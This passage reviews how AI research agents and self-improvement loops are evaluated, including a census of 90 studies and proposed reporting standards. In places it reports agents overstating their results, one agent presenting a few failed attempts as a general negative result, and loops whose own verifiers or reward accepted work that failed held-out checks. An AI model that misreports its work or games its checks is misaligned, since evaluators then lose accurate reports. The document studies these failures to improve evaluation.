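If agents do 80 per cent of the work 100 times as fast, the work as a whole is only about 4.8 times as fast, because people still need the same time for the other 20 per cent. The essay acknowledges uncertainty about whether open-ended research is such a bottleneck.

### Epoch AI's unseen training method

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its InnovationEval evaluation to test whether agents could invent a method when progress is measurable. InnovationEval compares agents with a recent paper that the models had never seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

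In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the best efforts of recent frontier models achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's performance gains, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Hypothetically, if ordinary training scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent at this level would have scored 51.5. In a longer report with the same title, Owen (2026) answers the question with "No" and describes the evidence as early.

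The result complicates the argument about scored tasks, because inventing a good method seems to be hard for current agents even when they can measure success. The outcome here is a number, so the agents should have come much closer if a missing metric were the only obstacle.

SDPO is also a demanding target, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked, and many human projects produce nothing comparable. A fairer human baseline would measure how much of SDPO's gain other researchers achieve with the same starting point and budget, without being told about SDPO.

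Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", meaning that agents overstate their success. An evaluator who relied on an agent's write-up would then overestimate its research ability. The TabPFN agent made a different mistake when it presented a few failed attempts as a general negative result. An evaluator can address both problems by rerunning the experiments and checking whether the results support the agent's claims.

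### Closing a workflow and closing a question

The shadow agents went from a question to a finished paper, but the questions remained open. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. A system closes a workflow when it can generate ideas, run experiments, write up the results and evaluate them in one cycle without human intervention, using its own evaluators to decide what to do next.

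Scientific closure requires three things from outside that cycle. The work has to satisfy several objectives that can't be reduced to one number. Someone or something independent of the system has to check it. Other researchers must be able to challenge the result, reuse it and build it into their own work.

Suppose an agent proposes a new drug molecule, a model predicts that it will bind to its target, and a second model from the same family approves the report. The workflow is complete, but nobody knows whether the molecule works. A laboratory test would validate the prediction independently, and other groups would still need to replicate the result.

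Wang and colleagues audited 21 systems for automated research. Seventeen of them, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine and AIDE, the forerunner of AIDE², used a single score to decide which results to keep or how to continue. This supports the premise that most loops select for one measure. Fifteen systems relied on internal validation without any serious outside check, and 19 ended with a score or a report and gave other researchers no regular way to respond.

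These counts depend on the researchers' own labels, and the audit covered only systems with enough public information to classify. The standard is also strict because it requires uptake, which a new paper by a human team would lack too. Failing that condition is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent conducted its research. Independent validation is more useful for evaluating conduct, since an agent can seek it during a project.

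Some systems already build in outside checks. Robin, which searches for new treatments, does not count a candidate molecule as validated until laboratory assays confirm it. Another system, supervised by a mathematician, writes formal proofs that a separate program must verify. Wang and colleagues stress that an outside check has to affect what the loop does next, which a review cannot do if it arrives after the system has finished. Receiving reviews during the work is not enough either. In the shadow evaluations, the agents received them throughout the project and still didn't change direction.

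### Measuring conduct before and after self-modification

Laboratories sometimes report how much of their research AI leads or completes, but this measures who does the work, not how well it is done. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. That rate could rise even if people still chose every question and designed every experiment. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from ideas produced by AI.

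The observations from the shadow evaluations come closer to measuring research judgement than task scores do. Evaluators could give the same unpublished questions to an agent's versions from before and after a self-modifying run, with the same base model and budget, and compare how the two versions conduct the research as well as the papers they produce.

| Measure | What the tests recorded | How it could mislead |
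|---|---|---|
| Share of planned exploration done before committing | 5 of 42 hours in the Personas run | an agent can wait without exploring |
| Budget left when the agent's own reviewer still rejects the paper | over half in both main runs | an agent can spend money on useless work |
| Share of basic criticisms that lead to new data or a new design | low: mostly caveats and narrower claims | some criticisms are wrong |
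| Changes of overall approach after strong contrary evidence | none after the first day | constant switching also wastes time |
| Gap between claimed and independently measured results | a warning of overstated claims from Epoch AI | an agent can avoid the gap by claiming nothing |

None of these measures is enough alone. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget, so it would have scored better than Claude Opus 4.8 on a measure of unspent money, but its research had much the same faults. An improvement in conduct should therefore count as better research only if experts also judge the resulting papers to be better.

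Experts would have to decide which criticisms are basic and when the evidence against an approach becomes strong. Including some questions with a known dead end would make this easier. For example, if a hidden flaw in a dataset makes the obvious approach fail, evaluators can measure the resources the agent uses between the first clear sign of the flaw and a change of plan. They should also include questions on which an early null result is misleading and continuing with the approach would succeed. Otherwise, an agent that gives up quickly on everything would appear to have good judgement.

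The self-modifying loop must not select versions by these measures before the test, because an agent could then learn to delay its commitment or change direction at regular intervals.

Prime Intellect has published the traces and spending records from its training contest. Evaluators could use them to check, without paying for new runs, whether agents that abandon stalled ideas sooner also reach better results. If they don't, counting decisions to abandon ideas is probably a poor measure of judgement, at least on scored tasks.

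### Blinding and sample size

Blinding is easier in a before-and-after comparison than in the original shadow evaluations, because graders only need to be kept from knowing which paper came from the later agent. They can know that AI wrote both, since that knowledge affects the two versions equally. Evaluators would remove version names and other clues, randomise the order of the papers, and afterwards ask each grader to guess which was the later agent's. If graders guessed right much more often than chance, the blinding might have failed, although they could also have been guessing from quality.

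It is harder to hide which version of a system produced a log, because a new memory file or search tool reveals the later version. Evaluators could first convert each log into a plain list of events, such as an experiment, a review or a dropped hypothesis. Two people would then classify the events separately, and the evaluators would report how often the two agreed. Kirgis and colleagues note that reading logs leaves room for discretion and that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than other failures.

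The unit of analysis should be the question, not the event. One run may contain fifteen responses to reviews, but they all come from the same agent on the same project. With only two questions, an improvement on both could easily be luck. If the versions were equally good and there were no ties, one or the other would win both comparisons half the time. A two-sided result below the usual 5 per cent threshold requires at least six questions, and with exactly six, the later version would have to win on all of them.

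For differences in grades, disagreement between reviewers also matters. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. About half the variation in review scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Let *v* be the variance in quality between papers that one version might write on the same question, *r* the variance from a reviewer's subjective judgement, and *m* the number of reviewers per paper. If the errors are independent, the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ is

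$$n\approx\frac{7.84\times 2\,(v+r/m)}{\delta^2}$$

This is the formula used for the ignition test, with *v* + *r*/*m* as the variance. The table assumes *v* and *r* are both 0.5, based on the NeurIPS finding that about half the variation is subjective. The total variance of 1 is invented.

| True difference on the six-point scale | One reviewer per paper | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
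| 0.5 | 63 questions | 42 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 16 questions | 11 | 9 |

Adding reviewers helps at first, but it can't remove the variation between papers. With three reviewers per question, detecting a half-point difference requires 42 questions, 84 runs and 252 reviews. At $3,000 per run, the API budget alone would be $252,000. Finding three expert reviewers per question may be feasible because the original papers have several authors each, but co-authors' opinions are unlikely to be fully independent.

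A six-point scale may also miss improvements among weak papers, because two papers of very different quality can both receive a 1. Graders could instead compare the papers from the earlier and later versions of the system and choose the one that made more progress on the question. If they would prefer the later version's paper on 70 per cent of questions, evaluators would need about 47 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference.

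Evaluators should choose one main measure before the first run. Testing five independent measures at the 5 per cent level gives a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent difference when nothing has changed. Evaluators also need to finish every run on a question before the original paper becomes public, and prevent the later agent from inheriting notes from earlier attempts at the same question.

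## What published studies have and have not tested

Researchers can already use untouched test tasks, repeated runs and swap tests, so a survey could count how often they do. Most surveys of the field, such as the one by Ren and colleagues, classify methods instead. *AI4AI Survey* (2026), a preprint that draws on hundreds of studies, notes that the fragmented literature makes it hard to tell how much progress there has been.

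*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, is mostly a census of what studies of recursive self-improvement claim and which tests they report.

### How the census works

On 17 October 2026, the three researchers searched the preprint archive arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173 records, 106 of them posted since the start of September. They kept the 114 studies whose authors had built and run an improvement loop, tested the result and claimed an improvement, whether or not the loop had worked as intended.

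Of the 114 studies, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving. The other 24 mention the idea only as motivation and are not included in the main counts. Of the 90, only 52 change part of the system that runs the improvement loop. Another 25 change a component that the system uses later, and 13 improve something separate.

The census records answers to the same 30 questions about each study, such as whether the test tasks were also used to choose a checkpoint, and where in the paper each answer comes from. The answers cover which tests a study reports, not how well its system did. Each study then gets an evidence tier.

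| Tier | What the study reports | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | a demonstration without numbers | 2 |
| E1 | a gain, but no test beyond the development tasks | 7 |
| E2 | a test that is at least partly held out | 36 |
| E3 | also held-out scores across rounds, or for at least two full runs | 32 |
| E4 | also a comparison related to the improver, at a matched budget | 13 |

The tiers are only a rough guide to whether an improver got better. Studies can reach E4 through several kinds of comparison, including one between a changing and a frozen evaluator. Eleven of the studies that claim a better improver reach E4, but only four of those ran a swap test with matched budgets. AIDE² also ran one but is in E2 because the census found neither held-out scores across rounds nor repeated runs with held-out tests.

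### Product tests are common, process tests are not

| Test | Studies that report it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any test beyond the development tasks, even if only partly separate | 81 of 90 | 90% |
| Test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| Held-out scores across rounds, among studies that claim accumulating gains | 27 of 45 | 60% |
| Comparison at a matched budget | 33 of 90 | 37% |
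| At least two full runs, each with a held-out test | 20 of 90 | 22% |
| Null control, such as shuffled feedback | 17 of 90 | 19% |
| Acceptance rule that allows for noise | 17 of 90 | 19% |
| Swap test at a matched budget, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 | 15% |

Of the 27 studies that make up the difference between the first and second rows, 14 also used their test tasks for some selection and 5 held out only part of the main result. The other 8 do not explain how the test tasks relate to the loop, so readers can't tell whether they ran a proper test.

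Of the 90 studies, 66 report a single run of the loop or don't give the number of runs. Only ten show the loop's own scores next to held-out scores for the same rounds, which would let a reader see overfitting develop. Only six combine held-out scores across rounds, repeated runs with held-out tests, and a matched budget. Null controls matter most for loops that score many candidates.

Grading is also less independent in some fields than in others. Of the 90 studies, 65 use programs, exact answers or measurements to check whether the work is correct. The other 25 include open-ended work, and only one of them relies on human raters alone for its outside test. Four use a model judge, 15 mix several kinds of grader, and five report no outside test. Fourteen of the systems across all 90 studies can change their own evaluator, and eight of those have no fixed outside reference to check it against.

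### Why nearly every improver comparison is favourable

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some comparison related to that claim, and in 22 of those the proposed system did better. The exception, the Self-Taught Optimizer, had mixed results across base models.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver from the same start, matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver from the same start, no matched budget stated | 3 |
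| Changing improver against a frozen one over a whole run | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as a frozen evaluator or a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

This success rate is partly due to counting only studies that claim a better improver. A team whose comparison fails has less reason to make that claim, so its study is less likely to be among the 26. For example, Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test for AIDE², called it inconclusive and did not claim a better improver, so their study is not among the 26 and does not lower the success rate.

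Some unfavourable results probably go unpublished. Of the 90 studies, only one reports that its loop failed to deliver the intended improvement, and six report mixed results. If new improvers were no better than old ones, about half of all comparisons would still favour them by chance. There would then be about 22 unfavourable results alongside the 22 favourable ones, and nearly all of the unfavourable ones would be unpublished. A field this busy could have that many unpublished studies, but they seem unlikely to be the whole explanation for the favourable results.

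Choices within a study could have the same effect even if no papers were missing. Suppose a new improver is no better than the old one, but each team can try three independent comparisons and report the most favourable. Each team would then have a 7 in 8 chance of a positive result, and there would be about a 20 per cent chance that at least 22 of 23 teams got one. Real comparisons within a study are rarely independent, but a team can also choose the budget, the benchmark and the stopping point.

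A less suspicious explanation is that most of these comparisons test whether letting some component adapt helps, and it may well help. The count of favourable results can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that improvers are getting better. The size of each difference and its variation across runs would be more informative, especially if the researchers had fixed the comparison in advance. In the study of MedForge-RSI, a system for detecting faked medical images, researchers registered their configurations beforehand and found that the best result from a single run often did not recur with other random seeds.

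### How reliable are the counts?

A language-model assistant did the first round of coding. A human coder then checked it by independently coding a random sample of 30 studies, and the two disagreed on 177 of 900 answers. A third reader, who did not know which answers came from which coder, sided with the human in 174 of those cases. The assistant's answers therefore matched only 81 per cent of the final answers in the sample.

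The two codings disagreed most on one of the most important questions, whether the product test was fully, partly or not at all separate from development. They agreed for only half the studies, little better than chance. The researchers clarified their rules and recoded every study on the affected questions, again with the assistant's help. A separate coder checked the improver comparisons, so the 4 out of 26 figure is more reliable. No human reviewed the individual answers outside that check and the sample.

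The headline figure of 60 per cent is therefore probably too high. One study in the sample later proved ineligible, and 22 of the remaining 29 describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Ten of those 22 (45 per cent) tested on tasks that weren't used for selection. By subtraction, 44 of the other 68 studies (65 per cent) did so. If the human-checked rate of 45 per cent held for all 90 studies, about 41 would pass instead of 54. But the sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval around its rate runs from about 27 to 65 per cent, so the true figure could still be 60 per cent.

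Repeated runs are also rare in the human-checked sample, so this finding does not depend on the assistant. Three of the sample's 22 studies (14 per cent) reported at least two runs with held-out tests, compared with 22 per cent in the full census. The sample also suggests that researchers often describe their work more broadly than they test it. This gap appears in 55 per cent of the sample's studies, compared with 30 per cent in the full census. HELIX, for example, has "model-harness co-evolution" in its title, although its researchers did not train an updated model.

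The census also misses any study that doesn't use the search phrase in its title or abstract, even if its system is similar to those included. *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents* are both missing for this reason. Nor can the census cover experiments that companies keep private. Its percentages describe studies that present themselves as recursive self-improvement, not all work on self-modifying agents.

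### Older and newer studies

To see whether the pattern holds outside the search, the researchers coded 20 established works that another survey had picked as representative. Eighteen were not in the search results. The set includes the two missing papers and goes back to STaR, a 2022 method in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning.

Nine of the 20 studies tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, five reported at least two runs with held-out tests, and four matched their budgets. None had an acceptance rule that allowed for noise. Of the eight studies that claimed a better improver, seven reported a related comparison at a matched budget, but only the Self-Taught Optimizer study compared earlier and later improvers from the same starting point. The November version of *Hyperagents*, which appeared after the census closed, arguably did so too.

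Newer studies may be somewhat better tested. Of the 64 posted since 1 September 2026, 66 per cent tested on tasks unused for selection, compared with 46 per cent of the 26 earlier ones. The share using matched budgets rose from 27 to 41 per cent, and the share using both repeated runs and held-out tests rose from 15 to 25 per cent. With so few earlier studies, none of these differences is statistically significant. The interval for the change in testing on unused tasks runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 40, so practice may have hardly changed or may have improved a lot.

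### Gains that shrank under outside testing

Of the 114 studies, 24 report that a gain made during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. In six of these, a baseline or a discarded variant made the gain, rather than the proposed system.

Of the 90 studies in the main counts, only 26 compare development scores with an outside test in a way that would reveal a gap, and 22 of those report one. That proportion is not a reliable failure rate, because researchers who notice a gap may be more likely to publish both sets of scores. The 68 studies that report no gap are not evidence of a low failure rate either, since 64 of them could not have shown one.

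In several of the cases, a loop ran for too long. DataFoundry, which improves how a system prepares training data, performed best after two rounds, and a third lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. In a study of an agent that optimises its own harness, the fifth version of the harness scored below the initial one on two held-out benchmarks. Terminal-RSI kept its performance on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as training continued, but lost 2.4 to 3.0 points on other versions of the benchmark.

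Readers cannot see such declines when researchers report the version that scored best on the test itself, as 11 of the 90 studies do. In one study, researchers found that choosing a version of their baseline by test score would have raised its result from 46.0 to 49.0 per cent in one setting and from 29.0 to 32.5 per cent in another.

In other cases the loop's own checks were at fault. RSIAgent's internal verifier passed work that failed the official grading rubric. In one variant of R²Flow, which evolves an agent's written skills, most accepted edits raised the reward used in training but lowered the verified score on held-out tasks. More rounds would probably have lowered the held-out score further, since the loop was rewarding edits that reduced it.

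### A reporting standard for each claim

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* proposes that the evidence required of a team should depend on what the team claims. Under this standard, a team that claims only a better product would not have to run a swap test.

| Claim | Always report | Report where relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim | the claim and its scope; the tasks and graders used for development and for testing; how the team chose the reported version; candidates, seeds and cost | changes to the evaluator, with scores on a fixed reference; human repairs |
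| Better product | final and initial system on tasks unused for selection; how the test's grader relates to the loop's judge | a matched-budget comparison if the loop gets the credit; a null control or noise-aware acceptance rule if there were many candidates; a check of any model judge |
| Accumulating gains | outside scores at rounds chosen in advance, next to the development scores | how many rounds the claim covers |
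| Repeatable gains | at least two full runs from the same start, with outside tests, their spread and the quantity they estimate | the number of runs needed for the stated precision |
| Better improver | a swap test at a matched budget, with its uncertainty | comparisons with a frozen improver, as supporting evidence |
| Compounding | repeated swap tests over a stated period; the quantity that is supposed to grow; total cost | |

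Under the standard, the resource to match depends on the claim. Claims about the finished agents need equal budgets for running them, and claims about the loop that produced them need equal budgets for the search. Whether the loop was worth running depends on the total resources used, including those for failed candidates and human work.

One objection is that most groups can't afford all this. Two more runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine would cost about $44,000, and a decisive swap test could need dozens of runs. Under a strict standard, only the richest laboratories might be able to claim a better improver, and outsiders see only what those laboratories choose to publish.

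Some of the missing evidence would take little work to supply, though. Eight studies lack an explanation of how their test tasks relate to the loop, and one sentence in each would be enough. Three same-start comparisons have no stated budget. If each used equal budgets, reporting this would have raised the number of matched swap tests from four to seven.

Filling other gaps requires a different experiment more than a much larger one. Five studies compared a changing improver with a frozen one at a matched budget. Each team could replace its frozen run with the two arms of a swap test, which can be shorter than the original run.

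The objection is strongest for precise results. Two runs are too few to show that a gain is reliable. A small group can't settle the question alone, but its result could contribute to a pooled estimate if several groups tested the same improvers in the same way. A group that can't afford repeated runs has good reason to limit its claim to the one run it made, and the standard allows this.

### How much work concerns the research process?

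The census does not record how many of its systems do research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) provides a rough estimate. It sorts 1,250 arXiv papers from 2024 to 2026 by what each paper's system improves.

| What the papers are about | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement while the system is in use, including harness changes | 393 | 31% |
| Improvement through training | 340 | 27% |
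| Better evaluators | 318 | 25% |
| Automated research | 139 | 11% |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 | 5% |

Automated research's share of the papers depends on how the researchers collected them. They began with 871 papers, then added 379 on other topics that their first search had covered poorly. Even if all 139 papers on automated research came from the first search, they would make up only 16 per cent of it. The sorting is approximate because it relied largely on keywords in titles and abstracts, with corrections by one person.

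Chen and colleagues suggest that this group is small because research agents need long runs and expensive infrastructure, and because the most advanced work may take place inside companies. They also suggest that topics with easy automatic checks, such as coding and mathematics, allow faster experiments and easier publication.

Not all of the 139 papers are about improving the research process. Some describe systems that write scientific papers or search for better algorithms, and these systems can do research without getting better at it. Srikanth and colleagues similarly argue that existing research agents improve what they produce, while the efficiency of the research process stays fixed. Self-modifying coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine fall under harness changes.

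Chen and colleagues describe one way a system can improve without its method improving. A company may repeatedly train the same model on new sets of preferences, and the model may retain what it learned each time, but the pipeline gathers no knowledge about how to run the next round of training. They call this "scientific amnesia". Held-out tests of the model would show a gain after each round but would not reveal the amnesia.

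To detect whether a system improves its research process, evaluators would have to follow it across projects and check whether what it learned about method in one improved how it ran the next. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers has no category for this kind of improvement. They considered adding one, but left it as an open problem because they knew of no measurement in those papers that would belong in it.
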